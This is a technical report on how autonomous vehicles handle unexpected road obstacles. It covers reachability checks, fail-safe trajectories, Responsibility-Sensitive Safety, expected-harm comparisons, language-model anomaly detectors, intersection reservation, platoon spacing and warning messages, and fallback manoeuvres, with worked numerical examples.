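If a car is 40 metres ahead, moving at 20 m/s, and is assumed to brake or accelerate at no more than 8 m/s², its position after t seconds is between 40 + 20t − 4t² and 40 + 20t + 4t² metres. That is 56 to 64 metres after one second and 64 to 96 metres after two. The software widens each range to allow for the other car's length and measurement error. It then works out the area its own car would cover at each moment and checks for overlap. If there is none, the cars cannot collide during the period checked, as long as the other car stays within the assumed limits.

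An undetected object has no reachable set, so the software may approve a path straight through it. If the car detects an object but cannot identify it, the planner has to choose limits for the object's movement without knowing what it is. For the backwards-facing pickup in Phoenix, a reachable set that allowed only for movement in the direction the truck faced would have left out the path it took.

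Assuming the worst about every unknown object isn't practical either. Suppose an unidentified object is on the verge, 10 metres from the car's path. If it is a person who can run at 3 m/s, it needs at least τ = 3.3 seconds to reach the path, and the side-entry formula allows the car 34 m/s, which is motorway speed. If it is a deer that can run at 15 m/s, τ is 0.67 seconds and the limit drops to 2 m/s, slower than a jogger. A car that treated every bin and bush as a possible deer would be too slow to be useful. The planner therefore needs some evidence of how fast an object can move, even when it cannot identify the object.

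Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*. They point out that reachability tools need precise models of the environment and explicit definitions of the areas to avoid, which robots in open surroundings don't always have.

Reachable sets can still be used to check software that nobody fully understands. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a design in which a learned controller normally drives while a second program calculates reachable states a short time ahead. If the second program finds a possible collision, it hands control to a simpler safety controller.

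### Fail-safe trajectories

A path that is safe for the next second may still lead somewhere with no way out. Christian Pek and Matthias Althoff, at the Technical University of Munich, developed a method that prevents this by keeping a fail-safe trajectory ready at all times. This is a precomputed path that brings the car to a safe state, such as a standstill in its lane, if the intended path becomes unsafe. Their software repeats four steps several times a second:

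1. The planner proposes an intended path.
2. The software calculates the reachable sets of the surrounding road users.
3. It looks for a fail-safe trajectory that branches off a short way along the intended path, and checks both that first stretch and the whole fail-safe trajectory against the reachable sets.
4. If the check succeeds, the car drives the first stretch. If it fails, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory from the previous cycle.

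The car starts with a stopping plan it has checked and keeps that plan until it has checked another. It can therefore always stop safely, provided that the software has accounted for every relevant object, other road users stay within their assumed limits, and the car's brakes and tyres perform as expected.

The sofa violates the first of these conditions. If the fail-safe trajectory ends on the hard shoulder and an undetected sofa is lying there, the emergency manoeuvre steers the car into it. Water can violate the last condition. If it reduces braking from 6 to 3 m/s², the stopping distance at 30 m/s increases from 90 to 165 metres, so the car could run 75 metres past the end of its fail-safe trajectory.

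Developers can reduce the risk from undetected objects by requiring the whole fail-safe trajectory to lie in space that the sensors have measured as free. A car that has observed only 60 metres of clear road would then have no valid way to stop from 30 m/s and would have to keep its speed to 24 m/s. Under this requirement, the car checks its stopping distance automatically in every cycle. The check does not help if the sensors have wrongly measured an occupied space as empty.

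### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal driving rules that Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye proposed in 2017. The rules set minimum distances to other road users and prescribe a response, usually braking, when a distance becomes too short. They also require care where visibility is limited.

To follow another vehicle safely, a car must be able to stop behind it even if it brakes as hard as possible. Suppose both are travelling at 30 m/s. The car behind takes 0.5 seconds to respond, might be accelerating at 3 m/s² in that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s², while the vehicle in front brakes at up to 8 m/s². The car behind travels up to 15.4 metres while responding and 82.7 metres while braking, a total of 98.1 metres. The vehicle in front travels 56.3 metres before it stops if it brakes at 8 m/s², so the minimum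 gap is about 42 metres.

RSS guarantees that a car following the rules will not be to blame for a collision. If everyone follows them, there are no collisions. The guarantee depends on correct measurements of the other road users and on reasonable limits to what they might do.

This reasoning does not cover a sofa hidden by the vehicle in front. If that vehicle swerves at the last moment, the car behind has a stationary obstacle about 42 metres ahead and needs 90 metres to stop. If it only brakes, it hits the sofa at 24 m/s (86 km/h), even though it kept the correct distance from the vehicle in front. The planner could treat the road beyond that vehicle as a hidden area and stay 90 metres back, but on a busy motorway other drivers would keep moving into the gap.

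The assumptions about reasonable behaviour may also not hold for an unfamiliar moving object. A wheel that has come off a lorry doesn't brake or give way. An RSS analysis may correctly show that the car wasn't to blame for hitting it, which is useful to an insurer but doesn't protect the passengers.

### A plastic bag that might be a rock

All three methods can rule out actions, but they can't determine which risk to take when no action is certain to be safe. In that case, the planner can compare the expected harm of its options, meaning the chance of each bad outcome multiplied by its severity.

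Imagine a pale object in the lane ahead of a car doing 30 m/s. It is probably a plastic bag, but it could be a rock too tall to pass under the car. Let p be the chance that it is a rock, and let hitting a rock at full speed count as 1,000 units of harm. The other numbers are equally invented:

- If the car straddles the object without slowing, so that it passes between the wheels, the expected harm is 1,000p.
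- If it slows gently first, hitting a rock costs only 200. There is also a 1 in 2,000 chance that the driver behind runs into the car, at a cost of 400, so the total is 200p + 0.2.
- If it steers into a neighbouring lane that its sensors have observed to be clear, there is a 1 in 500 chance of a crash costing 1,000, which gives 2.
- If it brakes hard to a standstill, the chance of being hit from behind rises to 1 in 100, which gives 4.

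| Action | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straddle without slowing | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Slow gently, then straddle | 0.4 | 2.2 | 20.2 |
| Steer into a clear lane | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Brake hard to a stop | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Even when the object is almost certainly a bag, slowing gently is better than carrying on if the chance of a rock is above 1 in 4,000 (0.025 per cent). Once that chance reaches about 0.9 per cent, the best choice is to steer into the next lane if it is clear. If it isn't, slowing gently remains best until the chance reaches about 1.9 per cent, when hard braking becomes better.

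Hard braking looks bad here mainly because another vehicle is close behind. If the road behind is empty and the chance of being hit is only 1 in 10,000, the expected harm of stopping falls to 0.04, the lowest in every column. The car therefore needs to check behind it before deciding how to respond to an object in front. In traffic, a car that braked hard for every alarm would be hit about every three hours, assuming the 36 false alarms an hour from the earlier example and a 1 per cent risk each time.

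The available distance also limits the choice. Moving 2 metres sideways with a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² takes 1.6 seconds. Including the half-second delay, a vehicle travelling at 30 m/s needs about 64 metres to steer round the object and 90 metres to stop. At 10 m/s, it needs 21 metres to steer round the object and 13 metres to stop. So steering may be the only way to avoid an object detected late on a motorway, while braking is usually better in a town.

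Whether a car can straddle an object depends on the object's size, which the car can only estimate. If the car has 15 centimetres of ground clearance and measures an object as 12 centimetres high, with a standard error of 4 centimetres, there is a 23 per cent chance that the object is too tall. Mass is even harder to estimate, because an empty cardboard box looks the same as a full one.

Motion can be very informative. Suppose the object has a 10 per cent chance of being a rock and a 90 per cent chance of being a bag when the car first detects it. If a bag visibly flutters 80 per cent of the time, and a rock appears to do so 1 per cent of the time because of sensor noise, seeing one flutter reduces the chance of a rock to 0.14 per cent. The car can brake gently to gain time for this observation. If it first detects the object at 150 metres and brakes at 2.2 m/s², it will have slowed to 24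 m/s with 60 metres left, and can still stop if the object turns out to be solid.

Comparing expected harms is difficult because nobody knows these probabilities. A network's confidence score isn't a reliable probability for unfamiliar objects, and the harm values are partly moral judgements. If a developer gets the weights wrong, a correct calculation produces the wrong action, as may have happened when Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes. It therefore seems best to apply the physical rules first, keeping the car able to stop while that has little downside, and to compare expected harms when every remaining option carries some risk.

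The same table can be used for the flooded road, with different numbers. Slowing from 64 to 30 km/h greatly reduces the harm of hitting a rock, but it hardly helps in water deep enough to carry the car away. The second row would therefore be much like the first, and stopping or turning round would be better unless the chance of deep water were tiny.

Waymo's interim remedy avoided the decision by keeping cars away from roads that were likely to flood, but this depends on a warning. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that a journalist's robotaxi got stuck three times in Atlanta on 20 May, a month after Waymo introduced the remedy. Waymo told the newspaper that the flooding began before the weather service issued a flash flood advisory. The company didn't answer a question about flooding from other causes, such as a burst water main.

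The passenger said the car entered one flooded road at normal speed, so it may not have detected the water or may have treated it as safe to drive through. Under a bridge, she saw other cars getting through more easily in the left lane, where there was less water. Her car took the right lane and got stuck. A planner that can't measure depth could at least use the progress of other cars as evidence of which lane is easier to get through.

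### A fast check and a slow reasoner

A vehicle needs general knowledge to recognise that a flood is worse than a puddle, or that a traffic light on the back of a lorry doesn't control the junction. Large language models have much of this knowledge, but they can take seconds to answer. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that combines a slow language model with a fast check and a planner that keeps the robot's options open while the model responds.

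Before the robot sets out, a small language model converts descriptions of ordinary past scenes into vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for descriptions with similar meanings. While the robot is moving, an object detector lists what the camera sees, and the model converts that list into a vector too. In the simplest version, the software flags an anomaly if the similarity between this vector and the closest past one is below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the software flags about 5 per cent of ordinary scenes.

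A flag triggers the large model, which receives a description of the scene and chooses whether to carry on or take one of several recovery actions, such as landing a drone in a field or a car park. Meanwhile, the planner calculates a path to each recovery area. All the paths must be identical for the first K seconds, where K is the longest time the large model should need. The robot follows this shared stretch while it waits, so every recovery option is still available when the model responds. This constraint usually makes the robot slow down.

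Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot will then reach whichever area the model chooses. The proof assumes that the answer arrives within K, that the model of the robot's movement is correct, and that the robot can safely remain in the recovery areas. An undetected sofa in the recovery area would make the last assumption false, just as it would make a fail-safe trajectory unsafe.

In 500 simulated drone flights, AESOP reached the chosen recovery area every time. A planner that ignored the large model's delay succeeded in 23 per cent of flights, and one that looked for a recovery path only after detecting the danger in 15 per cent. This is strong evidence for keeping recovery paths available, although it shows only that the drone reached the chosen area, not that the choice was right. In a separate test on written aviation scenarios, GPT-4 recognised 89 per cent of the dangerous anomalies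 when it reasoned step by step, and wrongly called for a recovery action in 10 per cent of the harmless ones.

The simulation assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds. When the researchers queried the models over the internet from a real drone's computer, step-by-step answers took an average of 3.1 seconds from a GPT-3.5 model and 18.9 seconds from GPT-4. They used the faster model for their flights and chose K based on measured network delays. The drone diverted when another drone occupied its landing place, and carried on when the only anomaly was a keyboard on the ground.

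A car has much less room to wait. At 30 m/s it covers 93 metres in 3.1 seconds and 566 metres in 18.9. If it kept its speed for 3.1 seconds and then had to stop, it would need 183 metres instead of 90. Slowing at 2 m/s² while it waited would reduce this to about 146 metres. With a detection range of 60 metres, the car would have to brake hard at once and release the brakes only if the answer showed that it was safe to continue. Even starting from 24 m/s (86 km/h), it would slow to about 30 km/h in 3.1 seconds, and this hard braking would be unnecessary if the object were a plastic bag.

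The fast check also has weaknesses. In simulated driving scenes, the best version detected 95 per cent of anomalies, with false alarms in 5 per cent of ordinary scenes. But the researchers gave it a correct list of the objects in each scene, to separate its performance from the object detector's mistakes. If a real detector missed the sofa, the list would describe an ordinary empty road.

A version that compared whole images instead of descriptions detected 86 per cent of anomalies, also with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. When its stored images came only from routes where no anomaly had ever appeared, the false-alarm rate on the other routes rose to 57 per cent, because the system flagged unfamiliar streets as anomalies. A robotaxi fleet encounters unfamiliar streets whenever it expands into a new area.

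### Doing the slow reasoning in advance

Ganai and colleagues, some of whom also worked on AESOP, moved the slow reasoning ahead of the alarm. Their system, FORTRESS, regularly uses a vision-language model to look for places where the robot could retreat, which takes about 5.8 seconds each time. Another model takes 4 to 16 seconds to list types of danger in the surroundings, such as "near human" or "high temperature". The software stores the results.

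When an alarm comes, FORTRESS only has to compare descriptions of nearby places with the stored dangers and plan a path that avoids the dangerous places. The comparison takes 0.011 seconds, and planning takes 1.28 seconds on average. The comparison can distinguish between situations that involve the same object. On a construction site, for example, it treated a ladder as safe and a ladder with a person on it as unsafe.

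The team tested the full system on drones and the danger recognition on a legged robot. For road vehicles, they tested only written descriptions. The best version recognised 83 per cent of the dangerous descriptions and 98 per cent of the safe ones, averaging 90 per cent. Asking a reasoning model directly was slower and reached at most 86 per cent.

Stored answers go out of date sooner when a car is moving fast. In the 5.8 seconds the model takes to find a place to stop, a car at 30 m/s travels 175 metres and may already have passed the place. At 10 m/s it travels 58 metres, which is more manageable. FORTRESS also models dangers as fixed circles, and Ganai and colleagues leave moving obstacles and moving destinations, such as a gap in the next lane, to future work. These make up much of what a car has to deal with on a motorway.

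### Faster models and their mistakes

Language models small enough to run in a car have become much faster. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes a language-based driving planner that produces a plan in 43 milliseconds, or in 102 milliseconds with a ten-token explanation (roughly seven words). *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) uses a large model to update a stored summary of the scene every few steps, and a small one to control the car at every step using the latest summary. At the rates in the title, the large model replaces the summary every 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 6 metres.

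So delay is becoming a weaker argument against using language models in driving, but a model may be less accurate when it has no time to reason. In the aviation test by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-4's recognition of dangerous anomalies fell from 89 to 65 per cent when it had to answer immediately.

*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) tests a vision-language model that runs alongside the ordinary driving software and triggers a fail-safe response when something looks wrong. Each check takes about half a second on a powerful graphics card. On video clips made for the British driving test, the model detected 77 per cent of hazards, but only 38 per cent of its alarms were correct. It flagged 84 of the 180 normal sequences, so a car that stopped at every alarm would often stop needlessly.

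Runwal and colleagues aim to detect at least 90 per cent of hazards, with at least 80 per cent of alarms correct. They report meeting the second target, but only on still photographs of damaged roads. On video, the system met neither target. They conclude that the system must not be the only safety layer, and they haven't yet tested it on a vehicle.

They also tested models that had been compressed, a common way to make a model run faster by storing its numbers less precisely. One compressed version did slightly better than the alternative on the photographs but detected only 10.6 per cent of the hazards on video. It reported "Normal" most of the time, so its output did not look faulty. A developer who tested it only on photographs would have missed the problem.

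Training a model to make fewer unfounded claims doesn't always make it better at finding the real danger. *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025) describes a model trained to reason from early signs of danger, such as the brake lights of the car in front. In one tunnel scene, the model correctly connected an overheight load with the low roof and recommended braking. But it became worse at identifying the actual hazard in poor visibility and in blind zones at crossings and junctions, even though it invented fewer hazards there.

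In these places, the stopping-distance and hidden-area rules work without any understanding of the scene. A language model is therefore safer if it can request more caution or choose between paths that a physical check has already approved, but cannot raise the speed limit that those rules set.

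## What happens to closely coordinated traffic when one vehicle must brake or swerve?

A car that stops in time to avoid an obstacle, such as a sofa in the road, becomes an obstacle to the car behind it. On most roads, the gap between vehicles gives the next driver time to react. Coordinated vehicles can drive closer together so that the road carries more traffic, but this leaves them less room to brake or swerve without hitting one another.

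Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles*, tested how small the gaps between cars can get. To get more cars through each green light, they fitted an ordinary diesel Mercedes with a controller that receives the planned acceleration of the car in front by radio. On a former Berlin airfield, the Mercedes pulled away 2.95 metres behind two different lead cars. The drivers found this uncomfortable at first, but several hundred trials produced no critical situations.

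When the lead car braked at 4 m/s², the controller that had kept the gap most accurately while pulling away briefly commanded about 10 per cent harder braking. If every car in a line added 10 per cent, the sixth would need 4 × 1.1⁵, or 6.4 m/s², which it might not reach on a wet road. The team used a larger gap for these braking tests and didn't brake at the limit. They conclude that differences in brakes and tyre grip determine how closely real cars can safely follow each other.

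### Reserving space and time at a junction

An intersection manager treats a junction as a grid of tiles. An approaching car sends a request with its size, expected arrival time and speed, and exit direction. The manager simulates the car's path and works out which tiles it would cover at each moment. If no other car has reserved any of those tiles for the same moment, the manager confirms the reservation. Otherwise it rejects the request, and the car has to send another.

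At 15 m/s, a car 4.5 metres long takes 0.43 seconds to enter and clear a 2-metre tile of the junction, so a crossing car could enter the same tile half a second after the first. If the first car stopped dead on the tile, the second would be 7.5 metres away and would need about 20 metres to stop, even if it were warned after a tenth of a second. These planned near misses let the junction handle far more traffic than a signal can, but each car must ignore other vehicles that its sensors detect in the junction, or it would brake for every near miss.

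### A car that stops dead

Dresner and Stone (2008), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated what happens when a car fails in such a junction. They made one car stop instantly at a random place and stay there. Any car that touched it also stopped instantly and became an obstacle. The simulation ran for another 60 seconds, with traffic near the junction's capacity.

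With two safety measures added, the junction manager stopped granting reservations as soon as the first car failed and broadcast an emergency message. Cars that received the message stayed out of the junction if they could still stop. Those already inside began to react to what their sensors detected, but braked only if they predicted a collision, because a car that stops needlessly in the junction becomes another obstacle.

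The table gives the average number of vehicles involved, including the one that failed, when all the cars were autonomous.

| Safety measures | 3 lanes each way | 6 lanes each way |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 90.9 |
| No new reservations, no car receives the warning | 2.63 | 3.23 |
| No new reservations, 60% receive the warning | 1.89 | 2.69 |
| No new reservations, all receive the warning | 1.36 | 1.77 |

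Most of the improvement came from keeping new cars out, but the warning also cut the number of additional cars in the six-lane junction from 2.23 to 0.77. Dresner and Stone also added up the squares of the impact speeds as a rough measure of damage. Refusing reservations reduced this total by a factor of more than 25, and warning every car halved what remained.

To compare the managed junction with ordinary ones, Dresner and Stone assumed that an accident today involves only one vehicle. An accident with 3.23 vehicles is then more than three times as bad, so the managed junction is safer overall if accidents become at least 70 per cent rarer. A government report had blamed driver error for over 95 per cent of accidents. If only the other 5 per cent remained, about 16 vehicles would be damaged for every 100 today, so Dresner and Stone estimate a reduction of over 80 per cent.

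The calculation assumes one vehicle per accident at ordinary junctions, which favours them because many crashes there involve two or more. But it also assumes that autonomous cars make no driving errors and that mechanical faults cause accidents no more often than they do now. A driver whose tyre bursts today often has room to roll to the kerb, but a car in a tightly packed junction may not. If ten times as many faults led to accidents there, the remaining 5 per cent would become 50, and the junction would have 162 damaged vehicles for every 100 today if no car received the warning, or 89 if all did. The tenfold increase is invented, but the true figure could determine whether the junction is safer.

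### Reserving room to escape

Au, Fok and colleagues (2012), in *Evasion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles at Intersections*, call the original reservation system "not fail-safe" because a small mechanical error can cause a devastating collision. They accept that Dresner and Stone's safety measures reduce the number of vehicles involved in a crash, but object that cars already in the junction still have to improvise. Two cars may swerve into the same space, or a car may have nowhere to go because a slower vehicle is beside it. Their version reserves escape space before it lets a car enter the junction.

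The manager has a list of faults whose effects it can predict, such as a burst tyre, a stuck accelerator or a loss of power. For each request, it simulates every fault at every moment of the crossing and looks for a plan that would keep the other cars from colliding. A car can either continue as planned or steer in one of seven directions and brake. If any fault has no workable plan, the manager refuses the request. Different plans can reserve the same tiles, since the manager will carry out only one.

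With eight options per car, there are 262,144 possible plans for six cars and over a billion for ten, although the search stops at the first one that works. A plan can't prevent a collision that happens before the manager detects the fault. If a fault isn't on the list, the cars have to respond without a prepared plan. Au and colleagues see no obvious way to prevent every collision except to admit one vehicle at a time. They demonstrated the method with two small robots. When one robot's motors cut out, the other turned left to avoid it. They left the effect on capacity to future work.

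Later systems allow a wider range of behaviour. Arfvidsson (2024), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Intersection Management*, reserves a corridor of positions and times for each car instead of a single path, which lets the designer choose how much capacity to give up for safety. Arizona State University's *Smart transportation systems need to reckon with rogues* describes a manager that spaces cars so that any one of them can brake or accelerate unexpectedly at any point. Cameras detect when a car departs from its plan. The researchers injected 500 faults into 20 hours of simulated traffic. Of these, 110 could have caused an accident, but none led to a collision. With 110 trials, the true collision rate could still be almost 3 per cent.

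### When the obstacle sends no message

The car that failed in Dresner and Stone's simulation reported its failure immediately. A sofa that falls off a van in the middle of a junction has no transmitter, so the intersection manager keeps sending cars through the junction until a camera detects the sofa or a car hits it.

*Autonomous Intersection Management*, Dresner's doctoral thesis (2009), tested how late detection affects the number of crashes. When the intersection manager took five seconds to react, about as many vehicles crashed as when it reacted at once but no car received the warning. For short delays, each second of delay had roughly the same effect as 20 per cent of cars missing the warning. For longer delays, most crashes happened before the manager reacted, so the total approached that of the junction without safety measures.

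The results for a broken-down car apply fairly well once a car has hit the sofa and stopped, because the junction then contains a stationary car that can report a crash. They are less useful for the moments before. A car that swerves around the sofa may enter tiles reserved for another car, but its crash sensor sends no signal because it hasn't crashed. The Arizona tests are closer to this case because they included cars that braked without warning. A deer is more difficult because it can run onto other tiles after the manager has closed the first one.

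An operator could add objects to the list of faults for which the manager reserves escape space. But on a grid of 24 by 24 tiles, the manager would have to plan for 576 possible locations at every moment, and many requests would probably fail.

### How much room does a platoon need?

A platoon is a line of vehicles that follow one another closely under automatic control. If both vehicles start at speed v, the follower begins to brake t seconds after the leader, and their braking rates are a_F and a_L, the stopping-distance formula gives a minimum gap of

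vt + v²/(2a_F) − v²/(2a_L),

provided that the follower brakes no harder than the leader. The table uses a speed of 25 m/s (90 km/h) and a follower that can brake at 6 m/s² unless stated otherwise. The last column assumes cars 4.5 metres long, all driving at the gap for a 0.1-second delay.

| What happens | Gap with 0.1 s delay | Gap with 0.5 s delay | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both brake at 6 m/s² | 2.5 m | 12.5 m | 12,900 |
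| Leader brakes at 6 m/s², follower at 5 m/s² | 12.9 m | 22.9 m | 5,200 |
| Leader hits an obstacle and stops almost at once | 55 m | 65 m | 1,500 |

If a radio message reduces the delay from 0.5 to 0.1 seconds, every gap shrinks by 10 metres. This is most of the original gap when both cars brake equally hard, but less than a sixth of it when the leader stops instantly. Sidorenko, Thunberg and colleagues found that radio warnings allow shorter gaps in a platoon than automatic emergency braking with an ideal radar, even with conservative assumptions about the radio.

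The cars can use radio to share how hard each can brake. The leader could then limit its braking to 5 m/s² to match the follower, which would bring the gap back to 2.5 metres. The leader would need an extra 10 metres to stop, so this works only if it detects the obstacle from far enough away.

The 55-metre gap can be shorter only if the leader warns the follower before the impact. If the leader detects a concrete block 30 metres ahead and sends a warning immediately, the follower has 30 more metres to stop and needs a gap of only about 25 metres. A leader that hits a sofa would probably push it along and lose much less speed, so 55 metres is close to a worst case.

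When the only danger is that the follower brakes less hard than the leader, a very short gap can be safer than a medium one. If the follower brakes at 5 m/s² and the leader at 6 m/s², they collide at a relative speed of 9 km/h with a 3-metre gap. With a 10-metre gap, their speeds have more time to diverge and they collide at 16 km/h. But if the leader hits the concrete block, a follower 2.5 metres behind hits the leader at 90 km/h, because it covers the gap before it begins to brake.

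*Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway* (2026) extends calculations like these to a whole platoon. It first works out which gaps and speeds are safe for two vehicles if the one in front brakes as hard as it can, then when the same guarantee holds for every vehicle in the line. The guarantee assumes that the vehicle in front slows no faster than its brakes allow, so it can fail if that vehicle hits a solid obstacle.

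### Braking harder can make things worse

A vehicle in the middle of a line has to avoid hitting the one in front and being hit by the one behind. In *How to Brake?*, Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025) simulated a line of three vehicles in which the first brakes for an unforeseen obstacle. Average harm was highest when the middle vehicle braked as hard as it could.

A vehicle that brakes as hard as it can to avoid the one ahead can be hit from behind, as an example with speeds, braking rates and delays taken from simulations shows. The leader brakes from 20 m/s at 6 m/s². The middle vehicle is 10 metres behind it at 18 m/s, can brake at 7 m/s², and starts after 0.5 seconds. The last vehicle is 8 metres further back at 20 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.8 seconds. If the middle vehicle brakes at full power, it would have stopped 11 metres short of the leader, but the last vehicle hits it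 at a relative speed of about 19 km/h. If it brakes at about 4.8 m/s², all three stop without touching.

Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to set the middle vehicle's braking from moment to moment. On average, the network caused less harm than the best constant braking rate, and in one scenario it accelerated briefly before braking hard. Their combined system predicts the harm from the network's plan and from the best constant rate, then uses the option with less predicted harm.

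Coordinated braking depends on the leader slowing down as predicted. A middle vehicle that gives up its spare room to protect the one behind is in more danger if the leader hits the obstacle and stops short. The system therefore needs the leader's estimate of whether it can stop in time, as well as how hard it is braking.

A follower may also have to brake before the leader does. If a crate falls off the second lorry in a platoon, the third has to react first. *Including Follower Dynamics in Beaconing for Platooning Safety* (2025) reports simulations of platoon vehicles driving 5 metres apart. A messaging scheme that accounted only for the leader's braking led to crashes when a follower slowed down. A version that also accounted for followers' braking kept the vehicles a safe distance apart, even when a follower braked to a stop at 6 m/s².

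### Swerving into somebody else's plan

A car that swerves around an obstacle enters space that its neighbours expect to use. Suppose two cars, each 1.8 metres wide, are driving at the same speed in the middle of adjacent 3.5-metre lanes, which leaves 1.7 metres between them. If one swerves 2 metres sideways at a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s², it closes that gap in about 1.2 seconds. A neighbour that receives a warning after 0.1 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² falls back 3.6 metres in that time. A neighbour that relies on its own sensors and takes half a second to react falls back only 1.5 metres. The warning is enough to prevent a collision if the neighbour's front is 3 metres ahead of the swerving car's rear, but not if the two cars are exactly alongside.

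A swerve in one lane can force a car in the next lane to brake, which can cause emergency braking among the cars behind it. The group needs a way to revise its plans within about a second.

With a priority rule, the swerving car takes the path it needs and the others choose new ones in a fixed order, each treating the paths already chosen as occupied. This is quick, but the last car may have no safe path left. Reserving escape space, such as an empty hard shoulder or an unused slot in the next lane, avoids that problem but reduces the road's capacity.

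The cars can also agree on joint fail-safe trajectories. A single car's fail-safe trajectory has to be safe whatever other road users might do. Joint fail-safe trajectories also have to avoid the intended and fail-safe trajectories of the other cars in the group. Any car can then switch to its fail-safe trajectory without waiting for the others to agree, and the plan still works if the message announcing the switch is lost. But the cars have to leave space for trajectories they will hardly ever use.

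Vehicles also need a way to cancel an agreement that no longer makes sense. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026), in *When Cooperation Should End*, studied lane changes in which one car asks another to open a gap. The process takes up to eight seconds, long enough for a car at 25 m/s to travel 200 metres. They added a cancellation message that the requesting car repeats every tenth of a second until the other confirms that it has stopped cooperating.

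In motorway simulations, letting cars cancel lane-change agreements halved the average time they spent on agreements that failed, and successful lane changes rose by 5 to 7 per cent at medium and fairly high traffic densities. The car cancels when it no longer has a reason to change lanes, so the results mainly concern efficiency. Cancelling because of an obstacle would need a different trigger, and the other car might already have moved or braked.

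### When messages go missing

At ten messages a second, a car moving at 25 m/s travels another 2.5 metres for each message lost before a warning gets through. If a tenth of messages are lost at random, three in a row are lost one time in a thousand, so an extra 5 metres of gap is enough for all but one warning in a thousand. If half are lost, the same protection requires 22.5 metres. Sidorenko, Plöger and colleagues derived formulas linking message delay to the minimum gap in *Emergency braking with ACC*, and used them to calculate the probability of safe braking when messages are lost. Real losses can come in bursts, for example when a lorry blocks the signal, and then repeating the message helps less.

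*Impact of Information Flow Topology on Safety* (2022) reports that platoon vehicles needed fewer emergency stops when they received messages from several vehicles ahead, even though some messages were lost. Massow and colleagues used only messages from the car directly in front, because messages from farther away are more likely to be lost and more senders put more load on the radio channel. A reasonable compromise would be to use messages from distant vehicles as early warnings but keep a gap that is safe without them.

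The effect of a lost message also depends on what a car does when no message arrives. In Dresner and Stone's junction, a car without a reservation has to wait outside, so losing the confirmation only causes a delay. But a car that already has a reservation keeps going unless it receives the emergency message, so losing that message can cause a crash. In a platoon, the safer rule is for a car to widen its gap as soon as messages stop arriving, although it can't create 50 metres of space in the first second.

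### Getting past an obstacle together

Coordination has clearer benefits once an obstacle has been detected. In *Connected Cooperative Control of Autonomous Vehicles During Unexpected Road Situations*, Andersen, Shen and colleagues (2017) argue that nearby vehicles can move more smoothly and safely if they share their planned paths and combine their estimates of each vehicle's position.

*FORESEE* (2026) reports that, in simulation, cooperative lane changes around a road obstacle raised average speed by 8 to 10 per cent and capacity by 942 vehicles an hour. The slowest cars gained most. Speed at the first percentile rose by 53 to 93 per cent, probably because cars no longer got stuck behind the obstacle waiting for a gap.

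Cars apparently don't need to coordinate over long distances to achieve this. *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (2026) describes simulations with a stationary obstacle in the right-hand lane, where a car could request space from any of several vehicles in the next lane. Most agreements involved one of the nearest two, and only about 1 per cent involved the third. Both sets of results concern traffic flow around an obstacle and don't show whether the first car to reach it, or the car just behind, would avoid a crash.

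### Can warnings prevent a pile-up?

The best argument for coordination on a motorway is that drivers acting independently already have pile-ups. A driver who watches only the car ahead can't react until that car brakes or crashes, so each driver's delay adds to the last. A radio message can reach every car with a radio at about the same time. It also helps a car without one if the car in front is connected, because the car in front starts to slow earlier.

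Suppose a line of cars is travelling at 25 m/s when the leader hits a concrete block and stops instantly. Every car can brake at 6 m/s², and any car that hits the one in front also stops instantly. The leader sends its warning only on impact.

| Gap between cars | How each car learns of the crash | Following cars that crash |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | Driver reacts to the car ahead after 1 s | All of them |
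| 20 m | Sensors react to the car ahead after 0.5 s | 6 |
| 20 m | Radio warns every car after 0.1 s | 2 |
| 2.5 m | Radio warns every car after 0.1 s | 21 |
| 55 m | Radio warns every car after 0.1 s | None |

The result for human drivers is too pessimistic, since many drivers look past the car in front and real cars rarely stop dead. But the comparison shows that the same radio can make a pile-up much smaller or much larger, depending on the gaps between cars. With 20-metre gaps, the radio reduces the number of following cars that crash from six to two. If the operator closes the gaps to 2.5 metres because warnings arrive faster, 21 crash, although the last few hit at low speed.

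Whether close spacing is acceptable therefore depends on what the leader might do. If it can stop within the distance at which it detects obstacles, the gaps need only cover radio delays and differences in braking, and about 13 metres is enough in the earlier example. If something could fall directly in front of the leader, or its detector may miss a concrete block, the following cars need much larger gaps or a lower speed.

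Low speed makes close spacing much less dangerous. At 30 km/h, a car following 2.95 metres behind a leader that stops instantly would hit it at about 24 km/h, but a gap of 6.6 metres would avoid the collision. Short gaps are therefore easier to justify for cars pulling away from a traffic light than for a motorway platoon.

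## What should vehicles do when they cannot continue, and what if many stop at once?

Even if every car behind an obstacle stops without a collision, they all still have to get moving again. A car that can't continue driving normally needs a fallback, which may be anything from slowing down to stopping in its lane. The milder fallbacks keep traffic moving but need more of the car's equipment to work. Stopping in the lane needs little more than brakes, so it is the easiest to engineer, but it can be the worst option for other road users.

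### Five fallbacks, from mildest to strongest

Slowing down needs working brakes and sensors that can still detect other traffic. It delays the passengers by a few seconds, but it is dangerous when the traffic behind is much faster, and it wasn't enough for the Waymo car that encountered the flood in San Antonio.

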